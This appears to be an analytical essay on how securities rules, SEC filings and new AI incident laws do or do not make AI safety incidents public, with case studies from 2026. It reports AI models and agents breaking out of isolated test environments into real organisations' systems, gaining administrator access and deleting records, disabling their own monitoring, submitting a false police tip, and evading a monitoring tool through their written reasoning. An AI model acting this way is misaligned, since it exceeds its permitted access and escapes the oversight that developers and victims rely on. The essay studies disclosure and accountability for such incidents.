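AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes giving insurers detailed AI disaster scenarios and asking what their total losses would be. The US government's terrorism insurance program already does this for attacks such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Insurers can estimate what a disaster would cost without having seen one, but they would still have to guess how often it would happen.

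Premiums for compulsory insurance might still be useful for comparing developers. If the same insurer charged one developer $4 million and a similar developer $10 million for identical cover, it had probably seen something worrying at the second, even if both premiums were badly wrong as estimates of catastrophic risk. But under current rules, investors and the public would see neither premium. A law requiring the insurance would also have to require developers to publish the premium and the coverage limit, and to buy at least part of the cover from an insurer they did not own.

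## Reading incident reports, and what cybersecurity rules show

US securities law requires a fast public report on only one kind of incident close to AI safety, the breach of a company's computer systems. In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two for rules that make public companies report material breaches within days and describe every year how they manage the risk. AI models have since broken into other organizations' computers. The rules would not have made most of these incidents public, even if every developer had been a public company, because they cover only harm to a company's own systems.

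### From discovery to filing

The incident rule is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the current report. Most companies have had to follow it since December 18, 2023. It works in four steps.

1. The company decides whether it has had a cybersecurity incident. The SEC defines this as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Rented cloud servers count as the company's systems.
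2. It decides whether the incident is material, "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it.
3. If the incident is material, the company files within four business days of that decision. It describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and the material effects on the company that have occurred or are reasonably likely.
4. If it does not yet know some of this, it says so, and amends the report within four business days of finding out.

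The four business days start when the company decides that a breach is material, not when it discovers the breach. A company that found a breach on Monday, March 2, 2026, and decided on Friday, March 13, that it was material would have had until Thursday, March 19, 17 days after the discovery. The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. But a company still investigating in good faith can take weeks to decide.

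The SEC wrote that an accident can be an "unauthorized occurrence", so a model that leaked customers' data by mistake could trigger the rule. The definition also counts a series of related occurrences as one incident, so a company cannot always treat 50 small leaks from the same flaw as 50 immaterial events.

The US Attorney General can delay a report by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T reported the theft on July 12, 84 days after learning of the claim. If someone stole a powerful AI model, the government might well seek a similar delay, so a month without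 a report would not show that no theft had occurred.

### The yearly description

Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to include a cybersecurity section in its annual report. The company must explain how it identifies and manages cyber risks, whether it uses outside assessors, whether it checks risks from its suppliers, and which managers and directors are responsible. It must also state whether cyber threats, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

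Form S-1 does not require the cybersecurity section described in Item 106, so Anthropic will not publish one until its first annual report. The part on suppliers deserves attention because an outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. But Item 106 covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so Anthropic could comply fully without mentioning what its models did to others.

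### Attempts to repeal the rules

Banks have led the opposition. Five banking associations petitioned the SEC on May 22, 2025, to repeal Item 1.05, arguing among other things that public reports conflict with confidential reporting to the authorities, according to LexBlog. They also said that criminals use the rule for extortion. In November 2023, before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack.

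The associations wrote again on April 10, 2026, asking the SEC to repeal both items, or to narrow them and add a safe harbor for forward-looking statements (summarized by freewritings.law). They object that Item 106 gives one risk more weight than any other. The letter, published by SIFMA (2026), one of the five associations, also asks for matching changes to the forms that foreign companies use, which would affect Alibaba. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq.

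The SEC had repealed neither item by the start of December 2026. Its November proposal to cut back rules on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Item 106 among the parts of Regulation S-K it would amend. The rules could still be repealed within a year or two, which would eliminate the only event-driven report that clearly covers the theft of an AI model.

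### What companies have filed

The SEC expected about 200 incident reports a year, but companies have filed far fewer. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures, including follow-up reports, by 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024. Fewer than 10% described a material effect on the company, even though the disclosure item is meant for material incidents.

One reason is that many companies filed early, before deciding whether the incident was material. Microsoft did so on January 19, 2024, a week after discovering that a state-sponsored group had accessed the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. In March it amended the report to add that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems, the detail most relevant to a company that builds AI.

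In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then led the SEC division that reviews filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and Item 8.01, the voluntary item, for everything else. Most of the reports that followed used Item 8.01, so a reader searching for incidents has to check both items. A report under Item 8.01 can mean that the incident was minor or that the company had not yet decided whether it was material.

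First reports have also been poor guides to the eventual damage. UnitedHealth reported in February 2024 that hackers had entered the systems of Change Healthcare, its payment-processing business. The company said it suspected a foreign state and had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. The attackers turned out to be a criminal gang. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country went unpaid for weeks, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion that year. Some first reports are more useful. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff for customers' data, it estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

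Research on breaches from before the 2023 rules suggests why companies might say little. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. Investors may have been partly punishing the secrecy, but the researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened.

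Investors also react mainly to harm that will cost the company money. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that successful cyberattacks hurt the targeted companies when hackers took customers' financial information, but otherwise had little impact. So a steady share price after an AI incident would be very weak evidence that the incident was harmless to other people.

### The SolarWinds cases

The most important enforcement cases grew out of one attack. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2024 the SEC fined four SolarWinds customers for playing down what the attackers had done to them.

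| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unisys | Its cyber risks were hypothetical | Attackers had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had reached a "limited number" of emails | They had also reached at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Only generic statements about intrusions | Attackers had entered its network | $995,000 |
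| Mimecast | Attackers had taken some code and credentials | What kind of code it was, and how many encrypted credentials they had reached | $990,000 |

None of the four admitted or denied the findings. Uyeda and another commissioner, Hester Peirce, dissented, arguing that the SEC was penalizing companies for leaving out details that did not matter to investors. Their objection has some force in the Mimecast case, since Mimecast had disclosed the breach several times, but it is weaker for Unisys, which described an event as merely possible when it had already happened to the company twice.

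The SEC was much less successful against SolarWinds itself. It sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, but Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that the SEC's claims about SolarWinds' statements after the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation," and that the legal duty to keep internal accounting controls did not extend to cybersecurity. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

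The claim that survived until then concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described the company's password rules and its limits on who could use which systems. The SEC alleged that employees knew the description was false. The judge let the claim proceed because investors could have relied on the page, even though the company had written it for customers. The SEC later abandoned the case, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The ruling is still relevant to AI developers' safety pages because it allowed a public company to be sued over a specific claim on its website, much as Massey was sued over its published accident rate.

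### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The models were doing hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

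The search began on July 23 and found the incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed anything. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the company had not yet contacted one of the affected organizations when it published.

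The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. After August 31, Anthropic published an assessment of all four incidents. It described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The October 26 prospectus also covered all four incidents. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that a model in one incident had gained administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

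| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | First public account | First SEC filing available to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 or later | July 24 | July 30 | October 26 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | After August 31 | October 26 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | Mid-August | September 24 | None, as OpenAI is private |

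Anthropic had no duty to file current reports until its registration took effect in November. Even if it had been public all year, Item 1.05 probably would not have applied. The models arguably acted "through" systems that Anthropic used, and nobody had authorized them to enter the organizations' networks. But the definition also requires danger to the company's own systems or information. The victims were the outside organizations, and Anthropic wrote that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

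A publicly traded victim might have had to file a report. If one of the organizations had learned of the break-in on Monday, July 27, and decided on Tuesday that it was material, its report would have been due on Monday, August 3. But it could not have made that decision before Anthropic called to tell it about the break-in. In one case, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. When the attacker is an AI developer's own model, the victim's disclosure can depend on what the developer chooses to look for in its logs.

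Even if Item 1.05 had applied, Anthropic could have met the requirement with one paragraph giving the dates, the number of organizations and a statement that it expected no material effect on its finances. It voluntarily published far more, including findings of a kind that no SEC form calls for. It concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness." In a simulation of one incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

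### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's case makes voluntary disclosure look worse. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the model reached four government systems in all.

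OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. It told the agency responsible on September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The email came 84 days after the event and almost four weeks after OpenAI found it. The company later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The public learned of the breach on September 24 from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

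If OpenAI had been listed in New York, it would probably not have had to file under Item 1.05, again because its own systems were not in danger. The victim, a government, had no shareholders to inform. The incident also looks small by the usual financial measures. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and the government found no evidence of access to personal records.

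The hack might have appeared later in other parts of a filing. Australia announced that it would investigate whether the hack broke the law, and a public company would have to consider whether to include that investigation in its legal notes. The company would also have had difficulty defending a risk factor warning that its agents "could" enter outside systems without permission once it knew that one had.

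### The AI incidents that Item 1.05 would cover

The Hugging Face breach comes closer to meeting the definition than the Medicare breach does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models in the Hugging Face breach defeated the software OpenAI used to contain them. They therefore arguably put OpenAI's own systems at risk before they reached anyone else's. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it would then have had to decide whether the incident was material. The financial cost to the company was probably small, but a failure to contain its most capable models might matter to investors who had heard it praise its safeguards.

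| Event | Whose systems or data were in danger | Would Item 1.05 apply to a listed developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals a copy of a model | The developer's | Yes, if material |
| A model leaks customers' conversations | The developer's | Yes, if material, even if it was an accident |
| A developer's agents switch off its internal monitoring | The developer's | Arguably, if material |
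| A model breaks out of its test environment and into another company | Both | Arguably, if material to the developer |
| A model enters outside systems through an open connection | The outsider's | Probably not |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The hospital's | No |
| A model gives the police false information | Nobody's | No |

Several of these have happened. ABC News reported that Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July, and that OpenAI said its agents had disabled their own monitoring. The rule works worst for harms that fall entirely on other people and best for model theft, which is a serious safety problem because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

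### Incident reporting under AI laws

Legislators have started to write incident rules specifically for AI. California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and a code of practice that most of the large developers have signed sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

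| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | A material incident that endangers the company's own systems or data | Four business days after deciding that it is material | The SEC | Yes, immediately |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | No, only an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
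| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, though the office must publish yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

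These laws cover harm to anyone, unlike the SEC's rule. But California set a very high threshold, defining "catastrophic" as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The break-ins by Anthropic's models injured nobody and caused far less damage than that. California's criterion for deception requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins don't seem to meet that criterion either, because Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. The Medicare breach also falls below the threshold, so the state probably had no right to a report on any of these incidents.

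OpenAI's agents that disabled their own monitoring are a closer case under California law. OpenAI's duty to report the incident would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company and how much danger the deception showed.

The EU's rules fit the break-ins best, because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. It is debatable whether the break-ins were "serious", and the rules may not cover victims outside the EU in the same way. If the deadline did apply, Anthropic had until July 29 to report the three incidents it identified on July 24. Outsiders can't check whether it met the deadline, because the AI Office does not publish the reports.

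Readers can still compare companies' reporting times with the deadlines. Within three days of finding the first three incidents, Anthropic had told the victims it could reach, and within six days it had told the public. OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government, which is longer than any of the three AI laws would allow for an incident it covered.

There is a good argument for keeping incident reports confidential. A detailed public report could help attackers before the victims have fixed the flaw, and a developer that expects publicity may investigate less thoroughly or write less down. Aviation regulators have long collected confidential reports of near misses for this reason. But they also publish what they learn, with enough detail for other airlines to act on. A yearly summary that combines all developers' incidents might contain too little detail for anyone to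 learn from, and it cannot help an investor decide which developer to trust.

### Checking one account against another

Because there are so few mandatory public reports, readers have to compare accounts from people with different reasons to speak. The simplest method is to write down five dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer found it, when the victim learned of it, when the public did, and when it first appeared in a filing. A long gap between the incident and its discovery suggests weak monitoring, and a long gap between discovery and the victim learning of it suggests reluctance to tell them. The Medicare breach had both gaps. OpenAI took about two months to find it and most of another month to email the victim.

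Readers can then compare successive accounts by the same developer. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In the later assessment it withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and that the evidence pointed to misalignment. It also wrote that the model in one incident had "deleted records," which it had not mentioned in July.

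To its credit, Anthropic published these corrections itself, and readers can check whether the prospectus reflects them. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Both statements match the later assessment. Investors would get a more complete picture if Anthropic also told them, in the same passage, that it had found biased reasoning and recklessness, and that its pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this severe.

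Companies' initial counts tend to rise. Anthropic's went from three incidents to four. OpenAI first named one victim of the Hugging Face breach, then disclosed nine days later that the agent had also reached accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). A reader should treat the first number as a minimum and check it again after a month or two.

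Victims are a useful second source because they have less reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face disclosed its breach in a blog post before OpenAI did, without naming OpenAI as the source. In Australia, Albanese said that the model had written files to an internal server. Novaknown points out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. If a victim is a public company, anyone can find its report by searching the full text of EDGAR filings for "artificial intelligence" or the developer's name, even when the developer files nothing. Governments also release documents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to reconstruct who knew of the breach and when, and found delays within the Australian government too.

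Some incidents become public only through employees and journalists. A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial covered only pressure from its lawyers. The case is a reason to be cautious about any list of incidents that a developer compiles itself, and it is consistent with the finding by Amir and his coauthors that companies withheld their worst cyberattacks.

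Public databases help with finding cases but add little independent evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. One entry, *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026), describes a compromised programming tool that put OpenAI's Mac applications at risk without any known breach of user data. This was an ordinary software security problem at an AI company, so counting such entries would reveal little about how often models misbehave.

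In 2027 readers will be able to compare two new documents, Anthropic's annual report and California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents. If the summary listed no incidents for 2026, it would not contradict anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published, because their known break-ins probably fell below the threshold for a critical incident. If it listed an incident that matched no public account, readers would know that some developer had suffered a serious incident without announcing it. They could then check every publicly traded developer's risk factors for new admissions.

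## Who checks a filing, and what happens when it is false

Few readers have time to compare every account of an incident, so most rely on someone else to check the filing. Several groups check filings, some before investors see them and others only after something has gone wrong. Each group checks different parts, and hardly any test AI models.

Suppose a developer states in its prospectus that its filters blocked 99% of requests for help with making weapons in its latest tests. A month earlier, its safety team had run a newer test using more recent tricks for evading the filters. In that test the filters blocked only 90% of requests, so ten in every 100 got through rather than one. The people who drafted the prospectus used the old test report, and the chief executive never saw the new one.

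### Lawyers and underwriters

A company's lawyers help draft the prospectus and normally ask for a document to support each factual statement. Semafor named Wilson Sonsini as the law firm on Anthropic's offering, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's. In the example, the lawyers would ask for proof of the 99% figure and receive the old test report, which supports it. They would learn about the newer test only if someone told them.

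The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, have their own lawyers and a financial reason to look harder, because investors can sue them over a false prospectus unless the banks made a reasonable investigation. The classic case is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), about a bowling-alley builder that went bankrupt soon after selling bonds to the public. The underwriters' lawyer had asked the managers sensible questions but had not insisted on seeing the minutes and contracts that would have shown their answers were wrong. The judge held that asking questions without checking the answers was not a reasonable investigation.

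By that standard, a bank selling a developer's shares should ask for the test report itself and any later results. The bank might still struggle to interpret them, since banks employ few people who can judge a safety test. Courts have not yet decided how far underwriters must go in checking technical claims about an AI model.

### What the financial auditor checks

The auditor examines the accounts, including the notes on lawsuits, and writes to the company's lawyers to ask about claims against the company. In an annual report, the auditor must also read the other sections and consider whether they are materially inconsistent with the accounts, but does not have to check whether they are true. For a prospectus, the auditor usually gives the underwriters a "comfort letter" about figures that come from the company's accounting records.

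The 99% figure would pass all of this, because it appears nowhere in the accounts and does not come from accounting records. The auditor would be more likely to notice if the developer wrote that nobody had made a significant claim against it over its models, but the notes to the accounts showed $300 million booked for such claims.

Two parts of the auditor's work are still useful to readers interested in safety. If auditing a legal reserve required especially difficult judgment, the auditor must describe it in its report as a "critical audit matter." Auditors of large public companies also give a yearly opinion on internal controls over financial reporting, the kind of controls that failed at General Motors. Newly listed companies can leave this opinion out of their first annual report, so Anthropic's first should come in early 2028.

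### SEC staff and their letters

SEC staff review every first-time prospectus and must review each listed company's reports at least once every three years. They send comment letters that ask the company to explain, support or change particular passages. In the example, they might well ask for the basis of the 99% figure, as they often do with flattering numbers in a prospectus. But they don't run tests or inspect models, and the developer could answer honestly with the old report.

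That exchange could still help outsiders, because the developer might name the test and give its date in the reply. Readers could then ask whether the developer had run a later test. Companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of a reply confidential, and a developer would probably do so for details that might help people evade its filters.

Anthropic's letters can appear from December 17, 2026, after the 20-business-day wait before publication. The wait for SpaceX's letters ended in the summer. EDGAR labels staff letters "UPLOAD" and companies' replies "CORRESP," and it holds years of correspondence with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI's letters will stay private at least until it completes an offering.

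### Short sellers

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a reason to look for false claims that everyone else missed. They have already exposed at least one safety problem in a technical product. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published security flaws that researchers had found in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and related equipment. The firm had bet against the shares and had agreed to pay the researchers according to how the bet turned out. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed vulnerabilities in the company's home transmitters, and in August 2017 it approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers.

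An AI model is easier to test than a pacemaker, because anyone can buy access to it. In the example, a short seller could send the filters a few thousand requests and find that many more than 1% got through. The developer could reply that the short seller had used different requests from its own, and it might cut off the account for breaking its usage policy. Short sellers also care only about flaws that will move the share price, so they would have little reason to investigate a danger that investors had already decided to ignore.

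### When a prospectus is false

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

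In the example, investors would therefore have to show that the difference between 99% and 90% mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that anyone lied. That the difference mattered seems likely if the developer had made its safeguards a selling point. The chief executive would have to explain why nobody asked the safety team whether the figure was current.

Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Suppose the developer sold as many shares as Anthropic did, about 1.13 billion, at the same price of $83. If they fell to $68 when a newspaper published the newer test, and every buyer sold at that price, the maximum damages would be:

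($83 − $68) × 1.13 billion = about $17 billion

The developer could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall. If the shares had first doubled and then dropped to $100, buyers could recover nothing under Section 11, however false the statement was.

Section 11 has two other limits. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and no later than three years after the offering. If a falsehood in Anthropic's prospectus came to light in 2030, it would be too late to sue under Section 11. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This gets harder once other shares enter the market. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the non-voting shares held mainly by its business partners will generally turn into ordinary voting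 shares when the partners sell them to outsiders. Someone who buys on Nasdaq after that may be unable to show whether their shares came from the offering or were converted.

### Lies, forecasts and silence after the offering

Investors who sue over false statements in annual reports, blog posts or interviews mostly use Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. It covers any statement connected with the buying or selling of securities, but investors must prove that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Their complaint must include facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand internal documents.

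If the developer repeated the 99% figure in its next annual report, a suit would probably fail if no executive had seen the newer test. Many courts look for someone who made or approved the statement and knew the truth, and they will not combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement. The case would be much stronger if the head of safety knew of the 90% result and approved the sentence anyway. The rule therefore gives executives an incentive not to ask what their safety teams have found, although deliberately avoiding the facts can itself count as recklessness.

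The 1995 safe harbor would make a forecast even harder to challenge. Suppose the developer wrote that it expected its filters to block 99% of dangerous requests next year. Even if it gave no meaningful warnings, investors would lose unless they proved that the company actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial offerings or forecasts that a company made before it began filing reports, so OpenAI's current forecasts don't qualify.

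The developer might also say nothing about its filters. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that "pure omissions" do not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. The rule does cover half-truths, which are statements that are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information. The Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules against companies that stay silent.

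| What the developer writes | Section 11, for a prospectus | Rule 10b-5, for later statements | What the SEC can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Our filters blocked 99% in our latest tests" (false) | Liable without proof of intent | Liable if someone responsible knew or was reckless | Sue, in some cases over mere carelessness |
| "We expect our filters to block 99% next year" | No safe harbor in an initial offering, though specific warnings may protect it | Usually protected if it comes with meaningful warnings | Sue, because the safe harbor covers only private suits |
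| "We tested our filters before release," without the poor result | Liable if the omission makes the sentence misleading | The same, with proof of intent or recklessness | Sue |
| Nothing about filters | Liable only if a rule required the information | Not liable | Sue if a rule required the information |

The third row is probably the most important for AI safety, because a developer that mentions its testing at all takes on some duty to describe the results fairly, while one that never mentions it may avoid a private suit.

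### What Boeing told investors about the 737 MAX

The nearest precedent for punishing a false safety statement is the SEC's antifraud case against Boeing over the 737 MAX. In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. Investigators identified repeated, unintended activations of MCAS, a flight control function, as a cause. A faulty sensor had been sending MCAS wrong data, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022).

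In November, Boeing's internal Safety Review Board examined what would happen if MCAS kept activating by mistake. It concluded that the pilots would have a high workload and possibly little time to save the plane. The board classified the problem as an "airplane safety issue" that required a remedy, and Boeing began redesigning MCAS.

That same month, Boeing issued a press release about the crash. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved the release. According to the SEC (2022), Boeing picked out facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The release did not mention the board's conclusion or the redesign.

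In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet. About six weeks after that crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in how the plane was certified. The SEC found that he already knew of information that called parts of the certification process into question.

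In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC charged them with negligence, so it did not have to prove that either meant to deceive anyone. The penalties went into a fund for investors who had lost money, not to the families of the dead.

Boeing made the misleading statement in a press release, so AI developers cannot assume that securities law doesn't cover their blog posts. The safety assurance was vague enough to resemble the puffery that courts usually dismiss, but it became a problem because Boeing had a specific internal finding that suggested otherwise. AI developers produce similar findings whenever they test a model before release.

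But the SEC acted almost four years after the first press release, and only after two crashes had led governments to investigate the plane. If MCAS had never caused a crash, outsiders might never have seen the Safety Review Board's conclusion. The penalty was also small for Boeing, which took in more than $200 million a day in 2018. And because Boeing settled, no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

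### The "AI washing" cases

The SEC has brought several cases over false statements about AI. Most concern "AI washing," meaning exaggerating how much AI a company uses or what it can do.

| Date | Company | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had not built this | $225,000 penalty |
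| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| January 2025 | Presto Automation, then recently listed on Nasdaq | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | Settlement with no fine |
| April 2025 | Nate, a private shopping app | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Contract workers completed them by hand | Lawsuit and criminal charges against the founder |

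These cases involved small companies whose AI did less than they promised, and none concerned a claim that a model was safe. The evidence was fairly simple, since an investigator could show that people were taking the orders instead of the AI. To prove that a developer had misrepresented its safeguards, the SEC might have to argue about the right way to test them.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive claims to customers, settled with Evolv Technologies over allegations that the company had exaggerated how well its AI-powered security scanners detected weapons, including in schools. The FTC does not have to show that investors lost money to bring such a case. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the FTC also had an inquiry into Anthropic open when the company filed its prospectus,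 although an open inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

In a case from the same month, Cruise, a driverless car company then owned by General Motors, admitted filing a false report with the federal road safety agency and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In October 2023, one of its cars had struck a woman in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, and had dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report.

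Private investors have had less success. Tesla shareholders sued over statements about the abilities and safety of the company's driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the shareholders had not shown that Tesla or Elon Musk knew the statements were false, which a Section 11 claim would not have required.

### Employees who know the truth

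In the invented example, only the safety team knew that the filters had blocked 90% of requests. Employees at real developers have also seen problems early. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach.

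A 2010 law, the Dodd-Frank Act, rewards people who bring the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. For a penalty the size of Boeing's, the award would be:

0.10 × $200 million = $20 million, up to 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer, and the law bars employers from punishing them. But the SEC can act only on violations of securities law, so a researcher would not qualify for an award by reporting that a model was dangerous, but might by reporting that the company had lied to investors about the danger. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, so a successful complaint could reduce their wealth.

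The protection from retaliation is also incomplete. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who first raises the problem with a manager can be fired before the protection begins. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report internally, but mainly at public companies. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers, including private ones.

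SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the agency. The rules apply to private companies too. In January 2024, a JPMorgan Chase subsidiary paid $18 million for breaking them in agreements with clients. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed terms that stopped departing staff from criticizing it.

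The SEC has not announced any charge against OpenAI over the complaint. It seldom reveals when it has closed an inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong, is still investigating or never started. In 2021, Frances Haugen gave the SEC internal Facebook research and alleged that the company had misled investors about harm to its users. No public SEC case is known to have followed from that either, but her documents gave journalists and legislators evidence that was not in any filing.

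### What weakens enforcement

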